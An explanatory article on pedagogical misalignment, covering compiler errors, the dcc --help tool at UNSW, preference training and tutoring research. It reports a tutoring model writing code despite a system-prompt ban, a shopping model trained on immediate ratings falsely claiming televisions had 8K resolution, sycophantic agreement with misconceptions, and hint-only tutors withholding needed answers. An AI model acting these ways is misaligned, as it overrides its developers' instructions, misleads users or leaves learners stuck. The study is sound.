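# Why general-purpose chat models over-help novice programmers, and what counts as pedagogical misalignment

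## How a beginner's compiler error reaches a chat model

Over-help, in the teaching of programming, is help that does a step for the student that they should have done and could have done with less help. Human tutors do it too, but the subject has drawn much more attention since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which answers questions in ordinary language and writes and repairs code. ChatGPT and its rivals run on large language models, systems that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it. A novice programmer, meaning a student in a first or second university programming course or the school equivalent, can paste a broken exercise into one of these chat programs and get a working one back. The exercise is meant to teach the student something. Pedagogical misalignment means that a model's behaviour systematically departs from that goal, through too much help, too little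 or the wrong kind.

A typical exchange starts with an error message from a compiler.

### Compilers and the errors they report

A compiler translates the code that people write into instructions that a computer can execute (UNSW, 2022). The first programming course at UNSW, the University of New South Wales in Sydney, uses C, an old and widely used language that leaves memory management to the programmer. Most comparable Australian universities have replaced C with Python for beginners.

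A compile-time error is a fault that the compiler reports while translating a program, such as a missing semicolon or an undeclared name. The program cannot run until the student fixes it. A run-time error appears only when the running program attempts an operation it cannot complete, such as following a reference that points to nothing. *Beyond the Traceback* (Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju, 2026) points out that the boundary is not strict. Python checks a file's grammar before running it, but reports a misspelt variable name only when execution reaches that line.

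Many mistakes produce no error message. *dcc*, a UNSW teaching page for its C students, shows a program that writes eleven numbers into an array with room for ten. GCC, an ordinary C compiler, translates it without a warning, and the program prints all eleven numbers without an error.

When a message does appear, beginners often cannot use it. In C, `i = 0;` stores zero in the variable `i`. *MACER* (2020) gives the example of writing this backwards, as `0 = i;`. A popular compiler reports that the "expression is not assignable", which is true but of little use to someone who doesn't know the technical meaning of those words. *MACER* also mentions missing semicolons that the compiler reports on the following line, where there is nothing to correct.

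Better wording would fix only some of this, because good feedback depends on what the programmer was trying to do, and a compiler has only the code. Salmon, Hammer and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging Without Error Messages*, give this as the reason sensible guidelines (short messages, no jargon) are so hard to build into compilers.

Locating the mistake is a separate difficulty. Another program on the UNSW page builds a chain of seven items and then tries to print eight. When compiled with GCC, it crashes with only the message "Segmentation fault", which means it tried to access memory it wasn't allowed to use. UNSW's own compiler for beginners, dcc, gives the line where the program stopped and the values of the variables at that point. This is a great improvement, but the mistake is one line earlier, in a loop condition that uses "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". The student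 still has to reason backwards from the crash to the cause, which is a good part of what programming courses are meant to teach.

Students do read compiler error messages. Wilson (2021), in *Do Developers Read Compiler Error Messages?*, summarises a 2017 eye-tracking experiment with 56 students writing Java. Reading the messages was about as hard as reading source code, and the students who found it harder did worse at the task.

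### One array, one missing value

*dcc --help* (Taylor, Renzella and colleagues, 2023) connected the beginners' compiler to a chat model. If dcc's own message is not enough, the student types `dcc --help`. The tool sends the program, the message and the line number to OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, a ChatGPT model that is now many generations old. For run-time errors it also sends the current values of the variables. The reply appears in the same window, under a warning that it may be wrong. Students in UNSW's first two programming courses requested 64,119 of these explanations in ten weeks, nearly 50,000 for compile-time errors.

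The demonstration program is tiny. These are its working lines, with comments added:

```c
int numbers[10];              // ten slots, numbered 0 to 9
for (int i = 1; i < 10; i++)  // i runs from 1 to 9
    numbers[i] = i;           // nothing goes into slot 0
printf("%d\n", numbers[0]);   // print slot 0
```

An array is a row of numbered slots, and C counts them from 0. The loop puts 1 into slot 1, 2 into slot 2 and so on up to 9. It never sets slot 0, so that slot holds whatever was in that memory before. Programmers call such a variable uninitialised. GCC gave no error, and the program ran and printed 0, which looks reasonable. dcc also compiles the program, but it adds checks that stop the run at the last line and report an uninitialised variable. This is a run-time error, which the student would not have seen with GCC.

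The instructions cast the model as a tutor helping a student and prohibited fixing the program or providing code. A reminder at the end repeated the ban on code. The reply correctly explains that `numbers[0]` has no value because the program declares ten elements but never assigns anything to this one before printing it. But it then recommends adding `numbers[0] = 0;` before the `printf` line. Reviewers found too much code in about half of the explanations they sampled.

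The extra line removes the error, and the program prints 0. But the reply never mentions that the loop starts at 1. The student may believe that C counts slots from 1. In that case, the student probably wanted to print the first number stored, which is 1, and the patched program prints the wrong thing. Or the student may know how C counts and have mistyped. The code alone doesn't show which is true, and a human tutor would probably ask.

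The patch and the proper repair, which starts the loop at 0, produce identical arrays and output, so an automatic marker that compares outputs would pass both. They match only because this loop happens to store each slot's own number, so starting at 0 also puts a 0 in slot 0. If the loop had stored `i + 5`, the patch would have left a 0 where a 5 belonged, and there would no longer be an error message to reveal the mistake. A student who pastes in the line can hand in a working program, never wonder about the loop, and start the next one at 1 as well.

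### What produces the reply

A chat model starts out as a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. In pretraining, developers train a neural network on an enormous amount of text, most of it from the web, to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of a base model that receives a question about the capital of France and continues with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. The model has picked up the pattern of a quiz but has not yet been trained to answer questions.

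In supervised fine-tuning, the developers continue the same prediction training on a chosen set of questions with good answers, until the model replies in that form.

Preference training comes next and works on whole answers. People compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one. In the classic method, developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to answers that resemble the preferred ones. The chat model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Fine-tuning trains the model to imitate a particular answer, whereas preference training moves it toward the kinds of answers people prefer and away from the kinds they reject. Lambert credits this stage with much of the warmth and polish that people now expect from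 chat models.

Since late 2024, developers have also relied heavily on reinforcement learning with rewards based on checks a program can run, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Some of the newest methods train several specialist models this way and merge them into one.

A deployed model usually also receives a system prompt, a standing set of instructions from whoever built the product, which the user normally does not see. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) describes it as the upper layer of a hierarchy, so the model should follow the system prompt where it conflicts with the user's message. In `dcc --help`, the ban on fixing the program was in the system prompt.

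Software joins the system prompt and the user's message into one text and marks the source of each part, and the model then continues that text. An instruction in the prompt only makes some continuations more likely, by an amount that depends on the model's training, whereas a compiler rejects a malformed line every time. A post in *The role of system prompts*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes company documentation stating that this model "does not always pay strong attention to system messages" and that future models would do better. Taylor and colleagues had repeated the ban on code in the user's part of the prompt, and the model still produced code.

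Placement still affects how well newer models follow rules, though no general pattern has emerged. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave five models 160 rules at once and moved the same rules from the system prompt to the user's message. Compliance rose by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku and fell by 8.7 for Gemini Flash. A tutoring prompt has perhaps ten rules, so these figures should not be applied to classrooms. They do suggest that a prompt that keeps one model from over-helping should be tested again on another.

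### Finishing and learning

The worry is that help can let a beginner finish an exercise without learning from it.

Professional developers mostly want a fix. In *How Should Compilers Explain Problems to Developers?*, 68 of them compared pairs of error messages. They preferred the better-argued message when neither offered a fix, but they would accept a poorly argued one if it came with a fix. That is sensible for someone with a product to ship. A programming course, however, sets an exercise so that the student practises writing loops and finding faults in them, and it has no other use for the program. A ready-made line takes away some of that practice without lowering the student's mark.

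Taylor and colleagues saw the code in the replies and judged that it was not pedagogically harmful. They may be right, but their paper cannot establish this because they had not yet assessed whether the tool helped students understand their errors. They offer only a cursory look at the final exam, which students took without the tool and which showed no significant drop from earlier terms.

On the other hand, a student who cannot read the message learns nothing from it either. Nearly half of all `dcc --help` requests came between 6 p.m. and 8 a.m., when teaching staff are hard to reach, and a beginner who sees only "Segmentation fault" and has no one to ask gets little valuable practice. Taylor and colleagues argue that beginners should focus on the language itself and learn to decode compiler output later, as the support is removed. They also cite research in which students gave cryptic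 error messages as a reason for changing their degree subject.

This is a good argument for explaining the message but a much weaker one for supplying the code. In the array example, the first part of the reply had already explained the error in plain words and named the slot with no value. A tutor could have stopped there, or also asked where the loop begins. Giving the line of code needs a separate justification, such as that the student had tried for an hour and was about to give up.

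A clearer explanation may not lead to better debugging. Before chat models, researchers spent years rewriting compiler messages by hand, and Taylor and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive.

### How to read an experiment on this

The exam comparison at UNSW shows why this question needs experiments. Students, exam papers and teaching all change from term to term, and any of these changes could hide a loss or look like a gain. In a randomised experiment, chance decides who gets the AI. With enough people, the groups then start out alike on average in ability, motivation and even traits nobody measured. If they differ at the end by more than luck would explain, the difference comes from the AI, provided the groups stayed apart. In a long course they may not, because students in the group without AI can use a chatbot at home.

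Experiments use different tests with different marks, so researchers often convert their results to a common scale:

effect size = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. On the usual bell curve, about two thirds of people score within one standard deviation of it. Suppose a test has a standard deviation of 15 marks, and students who practised with AI average 57 while the others average 60. The effect size is the difference divided by the standard deviation, −3/15 or −0.2. An average student from the AI group would then rank at about the 42nd percentile of the other group. An effect size of −0.5 would put that student at the 31st percentile, and −1 at the 16th. A weakness of this scale is that the same three-mark difference gives a larger effect size in a class of very similar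 students than in a mixed one, because the standard deviation is smaller.

Every such number has a margin of error. With 35 students in each of two groups, the 95% margin is nearly half a standard deviation either way, so the true effect could be a sizeable benefit or a sizeable harm even if the measured effect is zero. With 500 in each group, the margin shrinks to about 0.12 standard deviations. "No significant difference" in a small study therefore often means that the study had too few students to show whether there was a difference.

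Moraru and colleagues randomly gave 103 people either a standard Python error message or one of two rewrites by a language model, one brief and practical and one with more explanation. Each person had three attempts to fix one short program. Participants rated the brief rewrites as clearer and less tiring to read, but the rewrites produced no statistically significant gain in how many people fixed the program, how fast, or in how many attempts. Each group had only 33 to 35 people. If about half of each group succeeded, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about 23 percentage points, so the study could have missed a real benefit. The participants were also online workers who already knew some Python, and the rewrites came from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024.

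The experiment's outcome measure matters at least as much as its size. Participants could see the message while they repaired the program, so the fix rate measures performance with help. To measure learning, the researchers would have had to give them a new problem without the message. An AI tool can raise scores during practice and still lower them on an unaided test like this.

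## What counts as too much help, and in what sense it is misalignment

Long before chat models existed, teachers and designers of tutoring software had to decide how much help to give. Ken Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who built such software at Carnegie Mellon University, named this the assistance dilemma in 2007. According to LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma*, a short page from a research centre in Pittsburgh, students who get little help have to work things out for themselves, but they may flounder, get frustrated and waste time. A lot of help gives them information they would never have come up with, but they may pay less attention to it and forget it.

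LearnLab treats the question of how much help to give as the core of a much older debate between supporters of direct instruction and supporters of discovery, and doubts that either side will turn out to be right. The best amount of help depends on the goal of the lesson and what the student already knows. A tutor can't determine either from a pasted program and an error message.

### Reasons to hold back

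In 1976 David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross described good tutoring as scaffolding, meaning temporary support that fits what the student can do and that the tutor removes as the student improves. Educators often connect this with psychologist Lev Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development", the tasks a learner can do with help but not yet alone. Tutoring is most useful for these tasks. A student who writes loops easily needs no help with loops, and one who has never seen an array will get little from a hint about its first slot.

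In *The learner who does not learn*, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) point out that people who build software on the theory of the zone of proximal development often overlook that teaching moves the zone. A hint that suits a student on Monday may do too much for the same student on Thursday. They write that support fosters dependence if it never fades.

Some of the evidence comes from a 1975 study, described by VanLehn and colleagues (2007), in which Wood and Middleton watched young children learn to assemble a puzzle. The children learned most from tutors who gave them just enough information to move forward. Three tutors mostly showed the child the whole assembly and then asked the child to repeat it, which Wood and Middleton called "disastrous". Three tutors is a very small sample, and some of them may have shown everything because the child was already struggling.

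The psychologist Robert Bjork added the idea of desirable difficulties from research on memory. These are conditions that make practice slower and more error-prone but improve what people remember later, such as spreading practice over several days or trying to produce an answer before seeing it. If Bjork is right, smooth practice is a poor sign of learning, and students who judge a tutor by how well the session went may prefer a less effective one. But a difficulty is only desirable if the learner can overcome it, and a student who has no idea what "uninitialised" means will not work it out just by looking at the word for longer.

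Older tutoring software tried to control how much help students got by giving a fixed series of hints, from vague to specific. The last, called the bottom-out hint, stated the answer, and students soon learned to click straight through to it. Researchers call this hint abuse, and Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, see it as an early form of what students now do with chatbots.

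In *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors*, Kadir (2026) analysed about 943,000 logged events from ASSISTments, a tutoring platform for mathematics. When students tried the same problem again soon after a bottom-out hint, they got it right 83% of the time, compared with 50% after an ordinary attempt without a hint. The hint had just shown them the answer, so the 83% figure is not evidence that they could solve the next problem.

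*LLM Chatbots in High School Programming* (Valle Torre, Specht and Oertel, 2026) compares the typical chat model's answer to a bottom-out hint, the last hint in a tutoring system, which gives the solution. With a chat model, the student doesn't have to click through earlier hints to reach it. The paper also uses an older distinction between instrumental and executive help-seeking. In instrumental help-seeking, a student asks for just enough to get past an obstacle, for example by asking about the difference between `=` and `==`. In executive help-seeking, the student wants someone else to do the task. An unrestricted general-purpose chat model, which gives full solutions on request, will often do the task for a student who asked only for instrumental help.

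### Reasons to show the answer

The research discussed so far seems to favor hints, but another body of research, specifically on beginners, supports the opposite conclusion.

Working memory can hold only a few new things at once. John Sweller built cognitive load theory on this limit in the 1980s. A beginner hunting for the array bug has to keep track of the error message, C's syntax, the value of `i` on each pass and some plan for the search. That can use up the student's working memory, and the student may find the bug without noticing the rule behind it. An experienced programmer sees a loop that fills an array as one familiar object, which leaves plenty of room to think about what is wrong with it.

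Kirschner, Sweller and Clark (2006) argued in *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work* that discovery learning and similar methods ignore this limit. They interpreted half a century of experiments as consistently showing that teaching with minimal guidance is less effective and less efficient than teaching with strong guidance. One of the best-supported forms of guidance is the worked example, a complete solution with its steps, which students study before trying a similar problem themselves.

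A post on the website of *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, applies this to programming, though its author admits that doing so feels strange. The author finds it obvious that people learn to program by programming, but accepts the evidence that much current teaching gets this wrong, and concedes that the research offers few obvious answers about how to teach computing better.

Worked examples stop helping as students gain knowledge, and can start to hold them back, because students have to read an explanation they don't need and fit it to what they already know. Slava Kalyuga and colleagues named this the expertise reversal effect in 2003. It narrows the disagreement between the two camps, since both end up recommending a lot of support early and less later. They still disagree about the first weeks of a course, when students first encounter arrays.

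This research mostly doesn't justify a chat model handing over the repaired program. A worked example solves one problem so that the student can solve another. When a chat model repairs the assigned exercise, it solves the problem the student was supposed to practise on, and the student may never do a second one. A chat model could give a proper worked example by fixing the same kind of bug in a different program and then sending the student back to the original, but a student who writes "fix this" is not asking for that.

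The research poses more of a problem for a hint-only tutor, an AI system instructed or built to withhold full solutions. UNSW says its staff were training a successor to `dcc --help` never to give the answer explicitly. Sasha Vassar, one of the developers, says that leading students to a solution instead of handing it over is "necessary for learning". Kirschner and colleagues would dispute that it is necessary. A student in the second week of a course may learn more from studying a good solution than from being asked a series of good questions.

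### Five levels of help for one bug

The array program from the previous section, whose loop starts at 1 and leaves slot 0 without a value, shows how hard it is to find the right amount of help. A tutor could respond at any of five levels.

| Level | What the tutor writes | Too much for a student who... | Too little for a student who... |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restate the error | "Your program prints an array slot that never got a value." | is practising how to read compiler messages | thinks the loop filled every slot |
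| 2. Name the concept | "C numbers array slots from 0." | knows this and would have remembered it in a minute | can recite the rule but doesn't connect it with the loop |
| 3. Point to the line | "Look at the line where the loop begins." | is learning to trace a fault back to its cause | believes that arrays start at 1, so that the line looks right |
| 4. Describe the fix | "Start `i` at 0 instead of 1." | could have found it from level 2 or 3 | will change the number without knowing why |
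| 5. Give the code | `for (int i = 0; i < 10; i++)` | could have made the change from any earlier level | has never written a loop and needs an explanation of each part |

The order of levels 2 and 3 can change depending on the student's mistake. A student who believes that arrays start at 1 needs the concept, and could stare at the loop without seeing anything wrong. If the mistake is only a typo, the student already has the concept and just needs to look at the line. More specific help is therefore not always more help, and any single scale from "too little" to "too much" is a simplification.

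Levels 4 and 5 are almost the same here because the whole repair is one character. In a bigger exercise, such as writing a function that removes an item from a linked list, a student who was told the method would still have an hour of work to do. A rule against giving code therefore protects the student in the bigger exercise but not in this one.

The reply `dcc --help` gave does not fit on the ladder, because it combined level 1 with a level 5 patch in the wrong place. It did too much by writing code, and too little because it never mentioned where the loop starts.

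The table also leaves out asking what the program should print, which a human tutor might do first. Kadir has five levels of permitted reply. At the lowest, the tutor asks for the student's next step and gives no part of the solution. At the next three, the tutor may suggest a subgoal, state a concept without applying it, or name a procedure for the student to carry out. Only the highest level allows a worked answer.

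Questions have drawbacks for the student too. A student who has already spent half an hour on the loop may need level 4 help, and may reasonably resent being asked what they think the problem is.

### Other ways to help too much, and ways to help too little

Teachers tend to ban solution code first because it is the easiest kind of over-help to spot, but a sentence like "start `i` at 0" gives away just as much. A tutor can also give too much help through leading questions. If it asks what the first element's index is, then where `i` starts, then where `i` ought to start, the student only has to answer three easy questions because the tutor has already found the bug.

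A reply can be too long even if it doesn't spoil the exercise. A student who asks about one empty slot and receives six paragraphs on memory, compilers and good style may be worse off. In terms of cognitive load theory, the reply gives the student more to keep in mind.

Help can also come too early. If a student pastes in the exercise before writing any code, even a modest hint about the loop takes away the chance to plan it. Worked examples also come before the student's attempt, but they solve a different problem, so the student still has to work out the exercise.

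Failure to withdraw help is the hardest to detect, because each reply may look fine by itself. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz encountered a version of this problem. They asked a model to plan five learning activities for a described student, scored each choice in the plan against learning theory, and then trained a model to score higher in the cases where the first had done worst. The average score in those cases rose from 0.05 to 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average rating from 31 trained educators, who did not know which model wrote which plan, fell from 4.46 to 3.03. The score treated each choice separately, so it did not penalize the trained model for repeating the single best choice in all five activities, as if the student would learn nothing along the way.

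Models seem to tutor worse in longer conversations. *SafeTutors* (2026) tested ten openly available models on mathematics, physics and chemistry, and sorted tutoring harms into 11 groups, including revealing too much and letting scaffolding collapse. The share of replies with some teaching harm rose from 17.7% in single exchanges to 77.8% as conversations went on. These figures combine over-help with other faults, such as reinforcing a misconception, and the test did not cover programming.

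Under-help is also misalignment, as when a tutor keeps asking questions of someone who cannot answer them. Neagu and colleagues describe a student who has been stuck for hours and needs a direct answer. Kadir produced under-help by accident in a test where the model tutor was allowed to give a full answer but did so directly in only 14 of 20 cases.

Over-help is harder to notice than under-help. The program works, the student is pleased and the marks look normal, so the loss may not appear until an unaided test. Under-help annoys students immediately, and they complain or open another chat program that will just answer. Vassar puts drop-out rates in introductory programming at 30 to 40 per cent, which suggests that leaving beginners stuck is not a safe default either.

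A model can also give the wrong kind of help, whatever the length of its answer. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) introduces a test of whether a tutor still corrects a misconception when the student pushes for agreement. If a student insists that array indices in C start at 1, the tutor has to say that this is wrong. Agreeing would reveal no solution, but it would do more damage than writing the loop for the student.

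### How researchers define it

In *Pedagogical Alignment of Large Language Models*, Sonkar, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) introduced pedagogical alignment, the objective of training models to imitate effective teaching. They start from the common standard that a model should be honest, harmless and helpful, and argue that "helpful" means something different in education. A helpful tutor breaks a problem into manageable steps and gives hints rather than the answer. However, they instruct their example tutor to give a solution after the student has failed several times.

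This definition's weakness is that it assumes one theory of teaching. A worked example is a direct answer, so a model that opens with one looks misaligned even if the student would learn more from it. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar, 2026) also aims for guided problem-solving, but its tutor may sometimes reveal the answer to a substep and should avoid revealing the final answer. That rule works for a mathematics problem with several stages, but the array program has only one step, so revealing it gives away the final answer.

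Other researchers use similar terms more broadly. *EduAlign* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) aims for educational models that are helpful, personalised and creative, where "helpful" means giving honest, well-grounded and responsible guidance. Its basic definition does not include withholding answers. Two models could therefore both count as "aligned" in published work even if one gives solutions freely and the other almost never does.

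Google's researchers largely gave up on a general definition. *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (2024) found no agreed set of best practices in the research on learning, and a huge number of possible strategies whose value depends on context. A few months later, *LearnLM* (2024) called the ideal behaviour of an AI tutor "prohibitively difficult to define" and left the definition to the teacher or developer. Its models learn to follow whatever teaching instructions they are given, which may include "Do not reveal the answer."

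This is sensible for a company that sells to very different schools, and it avoids forcing one theory on all of them. But it judges a model by how well it follows instructions rather than by how well students learn, and a model that perfectly follows a teacher's bad instruction will teach badly.

Kadir's definition is the most exact, but it covers only part of the problem. Kadir defines pedagogical leakage as disclosure that nobody has authorised at that moment. It includes giving the answer or the decisive calculation, and narrowing the search so much that the student no longer constructs the key step, as the three leading questions above do. The same text can be a leak or a proper worked solution, depending on what the tutor has permission to do at the time. That permission has to come from the teacher, the platform's policy or an accessibility plan for a student who needs more support,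 so a student's request is not enough.

This definition covers timing and permission, which the others mostly lack, but it still leaves a lot to judgement. Kadir had three language models check the same 480 simulated attempts to extract answers for leaks, before any filtering, and they flagged 275, 41 and 16. Permission also depends on policy, so a school could authorise too much help and have no leakage under this definition while its students learned nothing. Kadir states that the work shows no gains in learning.

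All of these definitions describe a tutor's behaviour, because that is what a transcript contains. The outcome that matters is whether the student learned, which nobody can tell from a transcript.

### Three meanings of misalignment

AI researchers usually call a model misaligned when it acts against the intentions of the people who build or use it. Over-help fits that description in some cases but barely fits it in others.

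When a student pastes the array code into an ordinary chat program and writes "fix this", a model that fixes it does what the user asked and what the developer built it to do. A teacher may be unhappy, but nobody told the model that there was a teacher. This is still pedagogical misalignment, but the model is aligned with its user in the ordinary sense, and the problem is that people are using a general product for a special purpose. The case is less clear if the student also pastes in a sheet headed "Week 3 exercises", because a thoughtful human expert would recognize this as coursework and might at least ask whether the student wanted an explanation or a repair.

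The case of `dcc --help` is different because the model often wrote code when the tool's developers had told it not to. It disobeyed an explicit instruction, which is a failure regardless of one's theory of learning. Vassar commented that ChatGPT "can't help itself". The LearnLM team found that teachers and developers want to be confident that a tutor will follow such instructions even when a student tries to get round them.

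A model may break a rule without having a competing goal, either because it is bad at following long prompts or because the prompt asks for two things that conflict. For example, it is hard to explain precisely what is wrong with a one-character mistake without revealing the correct character. Following the rule doesn't guarantee that the student learns, either. A model that obeys the instruction "never give the answer" will keep the student in Neagu and colleagues' example stuck for another hour.

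The third meaning concerns training. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* contrasts preference alignment, which trains a model to be helpful and satisfy users, with instructional alignment, which sometimes requires the tutor to create friction by exposing a misconception. Kadir makes the related point that judging how helpful a finished answer is does not specify when a tutor should ask, hint, explain or tell. If the score used in training leaves out learning, training does not directly discourage answers that undermine it.

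This causal claim could explain both of the other cases, in which models help eagerly by default and follow instructions poorly. But a model trained this way need not over-help, because following a teacher's instructions is also a form of helpfulness that developers can reward. Adding a teaching goal to the training doesn't guarantee a better tutor either. When Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz tested this, educators' ratings fell.

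The distinction matters because each problem needs a different fix. If the default behavior is unsuitable, a teacher can give students a tool with different instructions. If the model doesn't follow instructions reliably, someone has to filter its replies or make it follow them better. If the training objective is the cause, only the people who train models can change it.

### Whose goal counts

The people involved in a programming course do not always share the goal that the student learns. A student with a deadline in a few hours wants a program that passes the tests, but a month later, in an exam without AI, the same student would rather have understood arrays. The teacher wants the exercise to give practice with loops, and probably wants the marks to reflect who can write one. The university wants these things too, but it also wants fewer students to drop out, and it cannot pay tutors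 to work all night.

Neagu and colleagues make the best case for letting students decide. They analysed 9,490 tutoring chats and found that students in real settings often ignored a chatbot's guiding questions and steered the conversation towards what they wanted. They argue that this behaviour, usually seen as avoiding work, can also be good self-management when a student knows what they need and the tutor has guessed wrong. In their view, skipping the scaffolding is "not necessarily detrimental" and often reveals a mismatch between the chatbot's plan and the student's goal.

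Neagu and colleagues are right that it isn't necessarily harmful when students don't follow the chatbot's lead, but their data can't show how often it is harmless. Their scores measure whether students followed the chatbot. They acknowledge that the scores don't measure whether students who did not follow it learned more or less.

The autonomy argument also has to account for the student's choice to take the course. Someone who enrols in introductory programming has, in a sense, asked to do exercises, and may later be glad that the tutor withheld an answer. Bjork's work gives another reason for caution, since people tend to mistake easy practice for effective practice. But the student has information that the teacher and the model lack, such as how long they have been stuck and whether the bug is related to what they are trying to learn. Kadir's rule that students can never authorise an answer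 ignores this information. A better rule might let students get answers freely on side issues, such as an obscure compiler setting, but make them work for the part that the exercise is about.

Another objection is that the exercise itself is out of date. Jake Renzella, who works with Vassar on the UNSW model, says that every industry is about increasing productivity "with one exception: education". But courses prepare people for those industries, and if professional programmers now leave loops to AI, it is fair to ask why students should write them by hand. A course might instead teach students to specify a program, read what the AI produces and test it. If students are no longer meant to write the loop themselves, an AI that writes it isn't over-helping, and a hint-only tutor that refuses to write it only hinders them.

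This argument is sound as a matter of definition, and it means that no one can call a reply over-help without knowing what the course is for. But over-help can still occur when the course has a different purpose. In a course on testing AI-written code, the student should be the one who notices that the line `numbers[0] = 0;` silences the error without fixing the loop, so a chat model that points this out unasked would be over-helping. To notice it, the student has to know that C array indexes start at 0 and be able to follow a loop in their head. Beginners have traditionally learned this by writing loops and getting them wrong. They might learn it just as well by reading and correcting an AI's loops, but a teacher who drops the old exercises risks that they won't.

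## Why training for helpfulness produces complete answers

A common explanation of over-help is that people in preference training judge a reply as soon as they read it, so their scores don't reflect whether a student learned anything. The mathematics behind this explanation is simple and uncontroversial. Whether this is the main reason chat models repair beginners' programs is less certain, because other parts of training also encourage them to do so.

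### From choices to scores

OpenAI described the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Its labelers ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt. A ranking of nine replies contains 36 pairs, each with a higher-ranked and a lower-ranked reply.

Developers fit the reward model to these pairs. Lambert gives the standard formula, which goes back to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952:

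```
P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))
```

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of two replies, and exp(r) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power r. Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring reply's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. The chances depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score would not change them.

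The penalty for each pair is −ln P, where P is the probability that the formula gave to the reply people chose. The penalty is close to zero if that reply already scored much higher than the other, and large if it scored lower. Training reduces the average penalty over many thousands of pairs.

The chat model then trains against the finished reward model. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024) gives the usual objective, which in slightly different notation is:

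```
maximise  E[ r(x, y) ] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)
```

The prompt is x and the reply is y. The chat model in training is π, which gives every possible reply a probability, and π₀ is the same model before this stage. E[r(x, y)] is the average score of π's replies. KL(π ‖ π₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is the average of ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over π's replies, and it is zero if the model has not changed. Developers choose β, and a larger β keeps π closer to π₀. Without this penalty, π would drift towards odd replies that the reward model scores too highly.

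In the exact solution to this objective, π gives each reply a probability proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β).

The training objective has no term for what the student can do next week. In OpenAI's 2022 set-up, the model wrote one reply, received its reward, and the episode ended. Raters can still prefer a hint if they expect it to teach more, but they have to guess how it would affect a student they will never meet. Their ratings therefore depend heavily on what developers ask them to judge. When people judged replies as tutoring in a comparison by Petukhova and colleagues, their most common reasons for not choosing GPT-5 were that it revealed the final answer and provided weaker scaffolding.

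Reward models have changed since 2022. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) trains both the older Bradley–Terry kind and a newer "generative" kind that writes a critique of a reply before scoring it. The critique may make the score more accurate, but the model still scores the reply before anyone knows what the student did with it.

### A full fix against a hint, with invented numbers

Suppose a model can reply in only two ways to the array program whose loop starts at 1 and leaves slot 0 empty. It can give the full fix, which is the corrected loop with a clear explanation, or it can give a hint by asking which slot the loop fills first. The numbers that follow are invented.

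Suppose 100 raters compare two replies to a novice's question about a bug, one giving the full fix and the other a hint, and 80 prefer the full fix. A week later, students take an unaided test with a similar bug. Of those who received the full fix, 50% find the bug, compared with 65% of those who received the hint.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the raters' 80% preference for the full fix means its reward is higher than the hint's by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. If β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the full fix by exp(1.39/0.5), or 16. A model that originally gave each reply half the time would then give the full fix 94% of the time. Even a model that originally gave the hint 90% of the time would give the full fix 64% of the time.

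Now suppose the raters wait for the test results. Each rater compares two students, one from each group, and chooses the reply given to the student who found the bug. If both students found it or both missed it, the rater tosses a coin. The raters then choose the hint in 57.5% of comparisons.

| What the rater compares | Raters choosing the full fix | Lead in score | Full fixes after training |
|---|---|---|---|
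| The two replies, immediately | 80% | 1.39 for the full fix | 94% |
| Two students' unaided tests, a week later | 42.5% | 0.30 for the hint | 35% |

The two scores use the same formulas but favor different responses. The later score is a much weaker signal because a single test result depends heavily on luck and on the student. If a developer added the scores together, the later one would need about 4.6 times the weight of the first impression for the hint to score higher.

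The result also depends on the student. Someone who has never written a loop might do better on the test after seeing the full fix, which would then be the better response under both objectives.

### Evidence that early ratings mislead

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether ratings given too early can make a model serve people worse. They trained small Llama models to give advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses. A larger Llama model played both the customer and the rater. A purchase scored −1 if it lacked the feature the customer needed, and buying nothing scored 0.

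When models in the shopping task were trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily but the real benefit fell below zero, so the average customer would have done better to buy nothing. One trained model described two televisions as having 8K resolution when neither did. When raters learned how the purchase had turned out before rating, satisfaction and benefit rose together. The models trained with hindsight also did better in a study with real participants.

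This is good evidence that a model can learn to please people in ways that harm them. But the harm came from false claims, and a correct repair to a student's program contains nothing false and does what the student asked.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, studied clarifying questions, which are closer to tutoring. They speculate that annotators who compare single replies favour a complete answer over a question, even when the answer assumes too much, because they can't see what the question would lead to. They therefore let simulated users reply to the question and labelled the pair only after the model's next turn. Across three small models, training on these labels instead of standard ones raised a score for matching the answers that different users wanted by 4 to 5 percentage points. In the array example, a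 tutor needs this kind of question to find out why the student started the loop at 1. But the study used factual questions with ambiguous wording, and asking what someone means is easier to justify than withholding an answer they have clearly requested.

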